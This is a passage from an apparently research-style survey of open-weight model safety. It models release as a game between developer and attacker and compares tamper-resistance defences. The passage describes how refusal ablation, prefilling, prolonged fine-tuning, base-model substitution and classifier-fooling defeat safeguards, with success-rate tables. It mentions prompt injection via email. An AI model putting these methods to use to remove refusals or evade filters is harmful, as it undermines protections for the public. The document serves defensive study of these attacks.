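| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

TAR minimises an average, but a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. The biosecurity average looks good because most of the 26 attacks failed, yet six brought accuracy above 50% and one recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The chemical and cybersecurity results are stronger because none of the 24 attacks in either subject came close to the undefended score. The defence also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It protected refusals much less, with jailbreaks after fine-tuning succeeding 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

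*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) proposes a method called SEAM, which doesn't try to block harmful fine-tuning but makes it damage the model. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and u the gradient of the loss on ordinary useful ones. SEAM trains the model so that these two point in opposite directions. A small training step of size η towards harmful answers then changes the loss on useful answers by about:

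−η(g · u)

If g = (1, 0) and u = (−0.8, 0.6), the loss on useful answers rises by 0.8η. SEAM lowers the attacker's payoff by making the altered model worse.

This calculation holds only near the released weights, because the gradients change as training continues. Even there, the attacker can reduce both losses at once unless the gradients are exactly opposite. In the example, a step against their sum, (0.2, 0.6), reduces each loss by 0.2η, so the attacker can keep the model useful but progresses much more slowly. The SEAM paper reports success against several adaptive attacks but leaves to future research attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

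Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, write down the larger game almost exactly:

minimise over θ the maximum over a of L_harm(a(θ)), subject to L_ability(θ) ≤ ε

The condition keeps the unattacked model useful, as Θ does in the original game. Sanyal and colleagues replace the maximum with a second neural network, which takes the model's activations on a harmful request as input and produces a low-rank change to the weights. They train the two networks in turns, the second to make harmful answers more likely and the model to prefer safe answers despite the change. They train general ability separately, on the model without the harmful change, so that the safety and ability goals interfere less with each other.

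In one test, defended models were fine-tuned on data that was 20% harmful. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained with AntiDote then gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of test requests, compared with 33.0% for TAR and 44.2% for a standard fine-tuned model. The attack was fairly mild, since the standard versions of the ten models compared gave unsafe answers to only 31.5% to 44.2% of requests.

TAR and AntiDote both underestimate the worst case. TAR averages over simulated attacks, and that average can't exceed the strongest of them. AntiDote relies on one network to produce the attack, and the strongest change that network can produce can't exceed the strongest change that any attacker could make. A developer can therefore see a very low training loss while h(b(θ)) remains high.

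### Attacks that involve no training

TAR and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested both defenses against ablation and against a single stock prefill. The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Ablation |
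|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% |

SEAM's penalty takes effect when an attacker trains the model, so ablation, which involves no training, doesn't trigger it. The SEAM model's score on a broad exam fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after ablation. The TAR model was more resistant, but it scored only 47.4% on the exam before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. The stock prefill had little effect, as did generic prefills in Struppek and colleagues' tests, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a better prefill would work.

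How much better TAR held up than SEAM is uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for the full ablation search on two of the three sets. On HarmBench, it reports 33% success in its main comparison and 77% in its analysis of search budgets. These can't both describe the same search, since ten randomly chosen ablations already reached 59% in the budget analysis. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails requests, with a different judge, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR resisted ablation better than SEAM in all these comparisons, by 15 to 60 percentage points.

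The ablation figures also depend on how many combinations of layer and strength the attacker tries. The full search covered 96 combinations, and a request counted as answered if any of them worked. The next table shows success against SEAM when the attacker tries fewer, either picked at random or chosen because they worked best on a separate set of requests.

| Combinations tried | AdvBench, random | AdvBench, pretested | HarmBench, random | HarmBench, pretested |
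|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 16% | 95% | 22% | 90% |
| 10 | 28% | 96% | 36% | 93% |
| 20 | 49% | 96% | 56% | 93% |
| 96 | 96% | 96% | 93% | 93% |

A developer who tried one random ablation would think SEAM was almost perfect. An attacker who can test ablations in private needs about five to do nearly as well as the full search. The figures for a single combination are more relevant to someone who wants to publish one altered model. By those figures, the pretested attack ranged from very effective on AdvBench to nearly useless on HarmBench.

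*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar weaknesses in three other models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Refusal ablation substantially increased harmful answers, as did prefilling combined with a malicious system prompt. The study recommends testing models against changes to prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

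### Longer and stronger fine-tuning

These defences might still be worth having if they stopped fine-tuning, which can teach a model new skills as well as remove refusals. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that researchers usually test them against attacks of a fixed length, although someone who holds the weights can keep training. They tested six defences on four open-weight models by training on harmful examples alone for three full passes through the data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models became almost as harmful as the undefended one.

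Some defences were weaker than others. One kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues trace the common failure to designing each defence against a limited attacker, such as one who makes a bounded change to the weights or trains for a few steps.

*TamperBench* shows how much a defence's success depends on which attacks its developer assumes. The researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. For one Qwen3 model, Booster reduced the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

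On the same benchmark, TAR reduced the worst harm score for Llama 3 by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on the exam before any attack, compared with 0.45 without the defence. An attacker with a private copy can also keep rerunning the same fine-tuning attack, which can fail on a TAR model from one random starting point and succeed from another.

Tamper resistance still has some value, because a defence that forces attackers to train for longer, or to accept a less capable model, raises k. In the example, though, raising k from 0.01 to 0.04 changes nothing. Raising it to 0.2 reduces the harm from 0.95 to 0.8 if the developer has released B, but only to 0.9 if it has released A. A few hundred extra training steps may stop a casual user, but they are a small expense for anyone who plans to share the result.

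### Using the base model instead

An attacker may not have to touch the safety-trained model. Developers often publish the base model too, and it doesn't consistently refuse requests. In the larger game, switching to the base model is an attack with the same result for every θ:

a(θ) = θ_base, so h(a(θ)) = h(θ_base)

The developer then can't reduce the worst-case harm below h(θ_base) by improving the safety training. This limit applies to every defence described so far in this section if the developer applies it after pretraining and also publishes the base model. TAR's experiments tested whether the method works, but they didn't restrict real attackers, who could still use the undefended versions of the same Llama 3 model that were already public.

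A base model is an awkward substitute at first. *TamperBench* gave an untampered Mistral base model a harm score of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version. A manual check suggested that the base model scored lower because it followed instructions poorly. But repeated tries help. Struppek and colleagues found that Qwen3 base models gave harmful answers to many requests within 115 tries, with no prefill.

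Fine-tuning removes most of the disadvantage of starting from a base model, at least as measured by harm scores for Qwen3 and Llama 3. After the harmful attacks in *TamperBench*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the version with later training. For Llama 3, the instruction-trained models usually ended up slightly more harmful than the base models, apparently because they gave better answers, not because they refused less.

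An attacker who uses the base model may lose more capability on difficult tasks. Much of a recent model's skill at reasoning and using tools comes from training after pretraining, and reproducing that training could cost far more than removing refusals. If the developer withholds the base model, an attacker must either tamper with the safety-trained model or do without those skills. If the developer publishes both, an attacker can avoid the safety training by using the base model, at least when seeking only knowledge that the base model already has.

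### Removing the capability

Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge that it still has. A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the pretraining data, so the model never learns their contents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Filtering protects the base model as well as the final one, which none of the later defences can do.

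An attacker can remove refusals on every subject at once with ablation or a short fine-tuning run, because only the way the model responds has to change. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find the information and put it into the model, subject by subject. Prefilling can't supply it, since the model has nothing correct to continue with. An attacker who has to collect the relevant papers first also gains less from the model, because finding and recognising those papers was part of the difficulty.

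Removing knowledge after pretraining has worked less well. Tamirisa and colleagues tested RMU, a method that reduced a Llama 3 model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy back to 64.9% on average. With two other methods that had achieved similar reductions, accuracy recovered to 61.3% and 65.8%. Some of this recovery may be new learning from the attackers' data, but such a quick return to nearly the original score suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

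The developer has to decide what to filter out before an expensive training run, and can't apply the method to a finished model. Some dangerous knowledge is closely related to ordinary biology or chemistry, so a strict filter may make the model worse at legitimate science, while a loose one leaves enough for a capable model to work out what was removed. An attacker can also supply the missing information by pasting a document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering is more promising for specialised facts than for general skills such as programming, which a model needs for harmless work but an attacker can misuse.

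What a developer changes during pretraining also matters. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested SafeLM, a small model whose developers had built safety into pretraining, and found that it too was brittle under attacks that required no training. Early safety training can still produce a model that contains the information needed to answer a request but refuses to provide it.

If refusals won't survive an attacker's changes, the developer needs to know how much harm the altered model could do. In a worst-case study, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, and the resulting versions stayed below the company's high capability thresholds. This result is compatible with the success of prefilling on gpt-oss-120b, because Struppek and colleagues measured how often the model would help, while OpenAI measured how capable its help could become. A model can therefore comply with almost every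 harmful request and still be safe enough to release by OpenAI's measure.

However, this conclusion depends on the strength of OpenAI's attack. Searching for the worst version of a model gives a lower bound on h(b(θ)), just as a suffix search gives a lower bound on what text can do. Attackers can also return to the same weights later with better training data, better tools and cheaper computing. A developer that relies on a worst-case test therefore needs the most dangerous version it could produce to fall short of the level of danger it considers unacceptable, by a margin large enough to cover improvements in fine-tuning for as long as people keep copies of the model.

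## Who moves when, and what the developer can foresee

So far the developer has moved first and the attacker has replied. In a conversation the order looks reversed, because the attacker writes a prompt and the model answers it. Several published game models of jailbreaking describe the conversation, or the training that prepares a model for it, so their results don't automatically apply to a release. The ORDER and FORESIGHT premises both concern the release. Under ORDER, the developer moves once, first and irrevocably, and under FORESIGHT, the developer knows the attacker's options and aims when choosing θ.

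### Release and conversation

Publishing the weights θ fixes the probability of every possible answer y to every possible prompt x. The developer releases θ, the attacker chooses x, and the attacker's computer then calculates y from θ. The developer makes no decision at that last step. Game theorists call a plan that covers every situation a strategy, and the developer commits to a whole strategy at release.

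Committing to a plan in advance need not cost anything. Let h(x, y) be the harm from giving answer y to prompt x. If the developer could set the answer to each prompt separately, using a plan f, then:

min over f of max over x of h(x, f(x)) = max over x of min over y of h(x, y)

On the left side, the developer publishes a plan and the attacker then picks the prompt the plan handles worst. On the right side, the developer sees the prompt before answering. The two sides are equal because the plan can include whatever answer the developer would have given after seeing each prompt.

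Real developers can't set answers one prompt at a time. Training that makes a model refuse a disguised request for a poison may also make it refuse a pharmacist's question that looks similar. If every model in Θ treats the two prompts alike, the developer has to accept either the harm from answering both or the lost usefulness from refusing both. A person who read each prompt as it arrived could answer one and refuse the other. Moving first is a disadvantage because Θ is limited and because the developer can't correct mistakes it discovers later.

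A company that hosts a model can act after the prompt arrives by filtering the answer, ending the conversation or replacing the model overnight. A conversation with a hosted model is therefore a contest in which the company and the user both keep making decisions.

### Three published games

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a jailbreak as a conversation with several turns. They call the defender the leader because in each round the defender commits to a response and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. However, their game tree begins with the attacker's opening query, so the attacker moves first despite being the follower. Both sides see the whole conversation. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other ending is worth 0 to both.

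In their example, an attacker asks the model to pretend to be "ExplodoBot3000". Rejecting the prompt is safe. Redirecting the conversation with a harmless tip also seems safe, but the attacker can then ask how ExplodoBot might explain smoke, which may lead to a jailbreak one turn later. Han and Zhu therefore propose a "Purple Agent" that simulates prompts the attacker might try next and blocks the dangerous ones in advance. They measure the remaining danger by how often nearby prompts would succeed, so a model that resists the current prompt is still at risk if 30% of that prompt's neighbours would work.

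These payoffs don't reward usefulness, so a defender who rejects everything gets the best possible score. The assumption of a shared history is a bigger problem for open release, and it makes the game a much better description of a hosted service than of a downloaded model. Someone running a private copy can delete a refusal, return to an earlier turn and try a different continuation, and can leave out the Purple Agent altogether.

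In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) explicitly have the attacker move first. The attacker chooses a prompt, and the defender sees it before answering. Their equilibrium requires the defender to give a best answer to every prompt, including prompts that this attacker would never send. They prove that if a safe fallback such as a refusal exists for every prompt, the defender gives only safe answers at equilibrium, because an answer that scored worse than the fallback could not be a best answer.

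The theorem assumes that the defender can choose each answer separately, the same assumption that let it commit above without losing anything. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by training an attacker and a defender in turns, freezing each while the other learns. The trained defender can still give unsafe answers, so the theorem describes the goal of the training and doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting weights.

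In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model and a defender model at the same time, looking for a Nash equilibrium between them. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning, and the defender sees only the new wording.

Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum assumption. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither helps with a harmless request nor properly refuses a harmful one. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This makes the attacker more useful for training the defender, but real attackers rarely care whether a model refuses harmless questions, so the payoffs don't accurately describe someone who downloads a model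 to misuse it.

The table compares these games with the one that Muhamed and colleagues used for their decoy defence.

| Game | Who moves first | What the other side sees | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhu | The attacker, with an opening query | The whole conversation | Conversation with a hosted model |
| Wen and colleagues | The attacker, with a prompt | The prompt | A single exchange, as a basis for training |
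| Paulus and colleagues | The attacker in each exchange, though both models learn at once | The rewritten request | Training |
| Muhamed and colleagues | The developer, with edited weights | The weights | Release |

A training game can still help a developer choose θ, since a model trained against a strong attacker may resist prompts better. But the opponent in training is usually much weaker than a downloader. Paulus and colleagues consider only natural-language attacks and suggest that filters for improbable text can stop other attacks, but these filters don't help once the attacker controls the software. In their Llama experiments, they had to use an abliterated model as the attacker because the safety-trained version refused to write attacks.

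### A commitment that nobody can withdraw

A leader's commitment matters only if the leader can't quietly change course. A developer that has published weights can't change the copies on other people's computers, so publication is a stronger commitment than most everyday ones, such as an airport police patrol schedule or an announced price, which can be changed later. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists the inability to rescind access or monitor use among the properties that distinguish open weights from closed models.

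Because of this permanence, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which developers open access where they can do so safely and otherwise wait, with testable safety criteria for each decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar option, staged release, in which progressively larger groups get the model. If the early groups use it through an interface, the developer can learn about attacks while it can still change θ. Once anyone in those groups has the weights, the developer depends on them to keep the weights private.

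The developer can also publish a new version later. A company hosting a closed model can switch every user to the new version at once, but as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. Publishing θ₂ after θ₁ therefore gives the attacker a choice, and the attacker can get the larger of these two payoffs:

U(θ₁, b(θ₁)) and U(θ₂, b(θ₂))

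The second release can't lower the maximum harm that attackers can do, because the old model remains available. Suppose that harm equals a model's capability multiplied by the attacker's chance of success. The old model has a capability of 1 and gives attackers an 80% chance, so it allows 0.8 units of harm. A new model with a capability of 2 and a 30% chance allows 0.6, so attackers will keep using the old one. If the new model's capability is 4, it allows 1.2 units, and the maximum rises even though the safeguards are much better.

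Updates help people who want a safe model. A company whose product inherited a flaw from the first version can switch to the second. An old model may also become less dangerous for other reasons, such as when software makers fix the security holes it can find. The developer moves more than once, but each release remains available after the next one arrives.

### Several kinds of attacker

The game so far has had a single attacker with known abilities and aims, but real developers have to consider bored teenagers, criminal groups and state laboratories. Zhang suggests describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave their assumptions about these attributes unstated, which makes their safety tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang recommends writing the assumptions down before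 testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial.

A Bayesian Stackelberg game can represent such differences. In the definition given by *EI-MTD* (2020), the follower belongs to one of several types, each with its own possible moves and payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. If type c has probability p_c, does harm H_c and replies with b_c(θ), the developer's problem becomes:

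choose the θ in Θ that minimises the sum over c of p_c H_c(θ, b_c(θ))

This can change which model the developer should release. In the two-safeguard game, attack a is the better attack on A (0.9, against 0.2 for attack b), and attack b is the better attack on B (0.8). Suppose that experts know both attacks, but casual attackers know only b. If a share p of attackers are experts, the expected harm is:

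safeguard A: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

safeguard B: 0.8

A developer who assumes that every attacker is an expert will release B. If only one attacker in five is an expert, A is far better, with an expected harm of 0.34. A remains better until experts make up six sevenths of all attackers.

Attackers' resources and aims matter as well as their numbers. An expert in biology may do far more damage with a successful answer than a casual user could. If experts are still one in five attackers, B becomes the better choice once an expert's success does more than 24 times as much harm as a casual attacker's.

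Someone also has to estimate the probability of each attacker type. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) leaves this to an expert who knows the application, and calls accurate probabilities a strong assumption. The assumption is even stronger for an open release, because the shares of expert and casual attackers can change after the developer has chosen. For example, an expert might publish a simple tool for attack a that casual attackers can use too. If the effective share of experts rose from 20% to 90%, the expected harm under A would rise from 0.34 to 0.83, and B would have been the better release.

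Defenders of running systems can revise their estimates of who is attacking them. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) describes a defender that starts with beliefs about the attacker's profile and updates them when it detects attacks. The company hosting a model could do something similar. If it starts with a 20% estimate that an attacker is an expert, and a certain alarm goes off in 60% of experts' sessions but only 5% of casual attackers' sessions, an alarm raises that estimate to 75%.

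A developer gets no alert when someone attacks a downloaded copy of its model. It can read research papers and look at the altered versions that people share, but attackers who publish their work may differ greatly from those who keep it secret. Whatever the developer learns can affect only its next release. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) assumes that every type of attacker knows the defender's policy, which suits published weights, but its game has several stages, and a released file can't adapt from one stage to the next.

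### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, defend the Stackelberg assumption as a cautious way to design audits of training data. Attackers rarely know an auditor's whole plan, but a plan that works when part of it leaks should also work when less leaks. This argument is sound for what attackers know but doesn't extend to what they can do. A developer who assumes a perfectly informed attacker can still be too optimistic if the most dangerous attack is missing from A.

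Developers can at least test against the kinds of attack that people already know. Tse and colleagues say that worst-case testing of open-weight models should cover fine-tuning, steering, direct edits, backdoor insertion, pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing weights less precisely), merging with other models, and distillation. They say that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these.

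Such lists grow over time. In 2023, Zou and colleagues attacked Llama 2 models by adding suffixes to prompts. A year later, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from the same models' activations could suppress refusals. A careful developer in 2023 could have tested every published attack on Llama 2 without trying Arditi's method.

A Bayesian game doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a list of moves for every type and a payoff for each move. Records of past attacks don't solve it either, because they contain only attacks that someone has already tried. Kim and colleagues consider it difficult even to learn a model of attackers from limited data such as jailbreak logs.

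The developer could add a type called "other" with probability ε. But to calculate its best response, the developer would need to know how well an unknown attack works against each possible θ. One cautious solution is to assume that it always succeeds. If R is the expected harm from known attacks, the total becomes:

(1 − ε)R + ε

This raises the harm from both A and B but leaves the better one ahead, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It can affect whether the developer should release anything. Suppose the benefits of release are worth 0.5 units and safeguard A allows 0.34 units of harm from known attacks. Releasing A is worthwhile if ε = 0, but if ε = 0.3, the expected harm is 0.54 and the developer should keep the model private. The developer can't calculate the right value of ε from the game itself.

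Some safeguards may also hold up better than others against new attacks. If a developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a new way of removing refusals won't add it to the model. That gives developers some reason to prefer safeguards that limit what any successful attack can obtain over those that block a particular method.

### Whether newer releases are harder to alter

If developers learned from each wave of attacks, newer models should be harder to tamper with than their predecessors. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases. He used several methods that estimate and remove refusal directions, and a newer one called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA). ARA adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that the outputs for harmful prompts become more like those for harmless ones, while the outputs for harmless prompts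 barely change. It does this without looking for a refusal direction.

For each model and method, an automated search tried 100 settings. Young then considered only the versions that hardly changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts, and picked the one with the fewest refusals on a small set of test prompts. An automatic judge, WildGuard, measured how many of 972 other harmful prompts this version still refused. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

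| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The newer models did not consistently resist better. Three of them already refused more before anyone edited them, which is a simpler explanation for some of the increases. The Gemma figure for direction-based removal depended on the prompts used. The newer Gemma model refused requests for malicious code 49.3 points more often than the older one, but it refused 6.8 points less often on the public test sets.

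Most of the differences are also uncertain because Young ran each search only once for the four larger pairs. Repeating the searches on the small Qwen pair changed the refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference after ARA disappeared. Young allowed for this variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase after direction-based removal was the only unadjusted difference that remained clear under both. Nobody checked WildGuard's judgements of the edited models against human ratings.

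The OLMo pair also shows that a new method can overturn an encouraging result. After direction-based removal, Olmo-3.1 still refused an average of 58% of the harmful prompts, compared with 21% for its predecessor. A developer who tested only these methods would have seen substantial progress. But ARA left Olmo-3.1 refusing 10.8%, and a public version edited by someone else refused only 0.7%. For Qwen3.8-27B, a public version refused 1.4%, while the best version from Young's searches refused 14.0%. These public versions lost little general ability, so a 100-trial search does not reliably show how much refusal a persistent attacker can remove.

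The pairs differ in size and architecture as well as age, and the study doesn't establish how much any developer had trained its model to resist abliteration. It provides little evidence that safeguards are steadily catching up. Even the clearest improvement wouldn't affect someone satisfied with OLMo-2, which remains available.

### Choosing when adversaries get the model

A developer also chooses when to release a model and who gets it first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this decision as a three-player game for models that can find flaws in software. The game is about attacks on software, not jailbreaks. An AI laboratory moves first by choosing how long to withhold a new model from an adversary. The adversary and a defender, such as a software maker, then compete over the same vulnerabilities.

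The laboratory chooses a window of W rounds, each representing a week. If W is 0, both sides get the model at once. If W is positive, the defender gets it immediately and the adversary has to use the previous generation until the window ends. An embargo keeps both sides on the old model throughout. The laboratory's payoff is:

defender's welfare − (cost of delay per round) × (number of rounds withheld)

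The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then need about nine weeks to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also study a shipped patch to work out what it fixes. Each step except shipping may fail and need another attempt. If a step succeeds with probability κ per round, it takes 1/κ rounds on average.

In the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Mythos Preview, whether the adversary or the defender finishes first depends on who has the stronger model. With Opus 4.6, the adversary needs an average of about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds to build an exploit from scratch, and the defender needs about 13.2 to ship a patch. If both get Mythos Preview, the averages fall to 7.1 and 10.2 rounds, so the adversary's lead roughly doubles. If only the defender has it, the defender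 needs an average of 10.2 rounds and the adversary still needs 11.7.

In the full game, improving both sides' models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's welfare. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first was better. With two vulnerabilities, the best head start for the laboratory to give the defender was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to this model, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

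The finding that early access helps is more credible than the figure of 168 days. Landolt and colleagues took the success probabilities from a panel of five AI-simulated experts, and they chose the penalty for delay themselves because no public data exist. When they varied the probabilities within the panel's range of disagreement, some period of early access was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. In the game, each side can also see the other's progress, and there are no competing laboratories. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in week five, the remaining 19 weeks of the window provide no protection.

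For an open-weight developer, an early-access window delays the irrevocable release of the weights and gives defenders time to prepare. This works best when defenders can remove the danger, as they can by patching software. People's vulnerability to a chemical weapon can't be patched, though governments could use the time to improve detection or treatment. The window also depends on early users not leaking the model, so giving them access through an interface is safer than giving them the weights.

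### Open models behind someone else's filters

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. The host moves after the developer and before the attacker. It sees θ and can read about known attacks before choosing its filters, instructions and monitoring. The attacker can study θ on a private copy but has to learn about the host's choices by sending requests to the service.

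Say an attacker has privately prepared a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model 90% of the time, and the host's filter stops 80% of those answers. The prompt then works on the service 18% of the time. The attacker can keep improving its effect on the model in private, but every attempt to get past the filter gives the host information. The host can respond by changing the filter or closing the account, while the developer can't change the weights it has already released.

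A host can also use randomisation that isn't available to the developer. Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide which of several models should handle each task. If the host draws the model at random and keeps the draw secret, it gets the benefit of a mixed strategy.

How much the filter helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for dangerous information can avoid the service and run the model privately, where the prompt works 90% of the time. The filter then stops only people without the hardware or skill to run it themselves. An attacker who wants to manipulate a company's own assistant, perhaps by hiding instructions in an email it will read, has to get past the filter because a private copy has no access to the company's files. For this attacker, the prompt works 18% of the time.

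Publishing the weights still makes the second attack easier. Suppose that without them the attacker could have found only a prompt that worked on the model 30% of the time. If the filter stopped the same share of answers, the attack would have succeeded 6% of the time. Release would then have tripled the attack's success rate, even though the service keeps its filter private.

The filter may also be less secret than the host thinks. If it is an open-weight classifier, attackers who guess which one can download it and test their attacks on both the filter and the language model. In *Claudini*, algorithms written by AI agents fooled one such classifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, more often than existing algorithms did. A host can make attacks harder to test in advance by training its own filter or adding unpublished checks.
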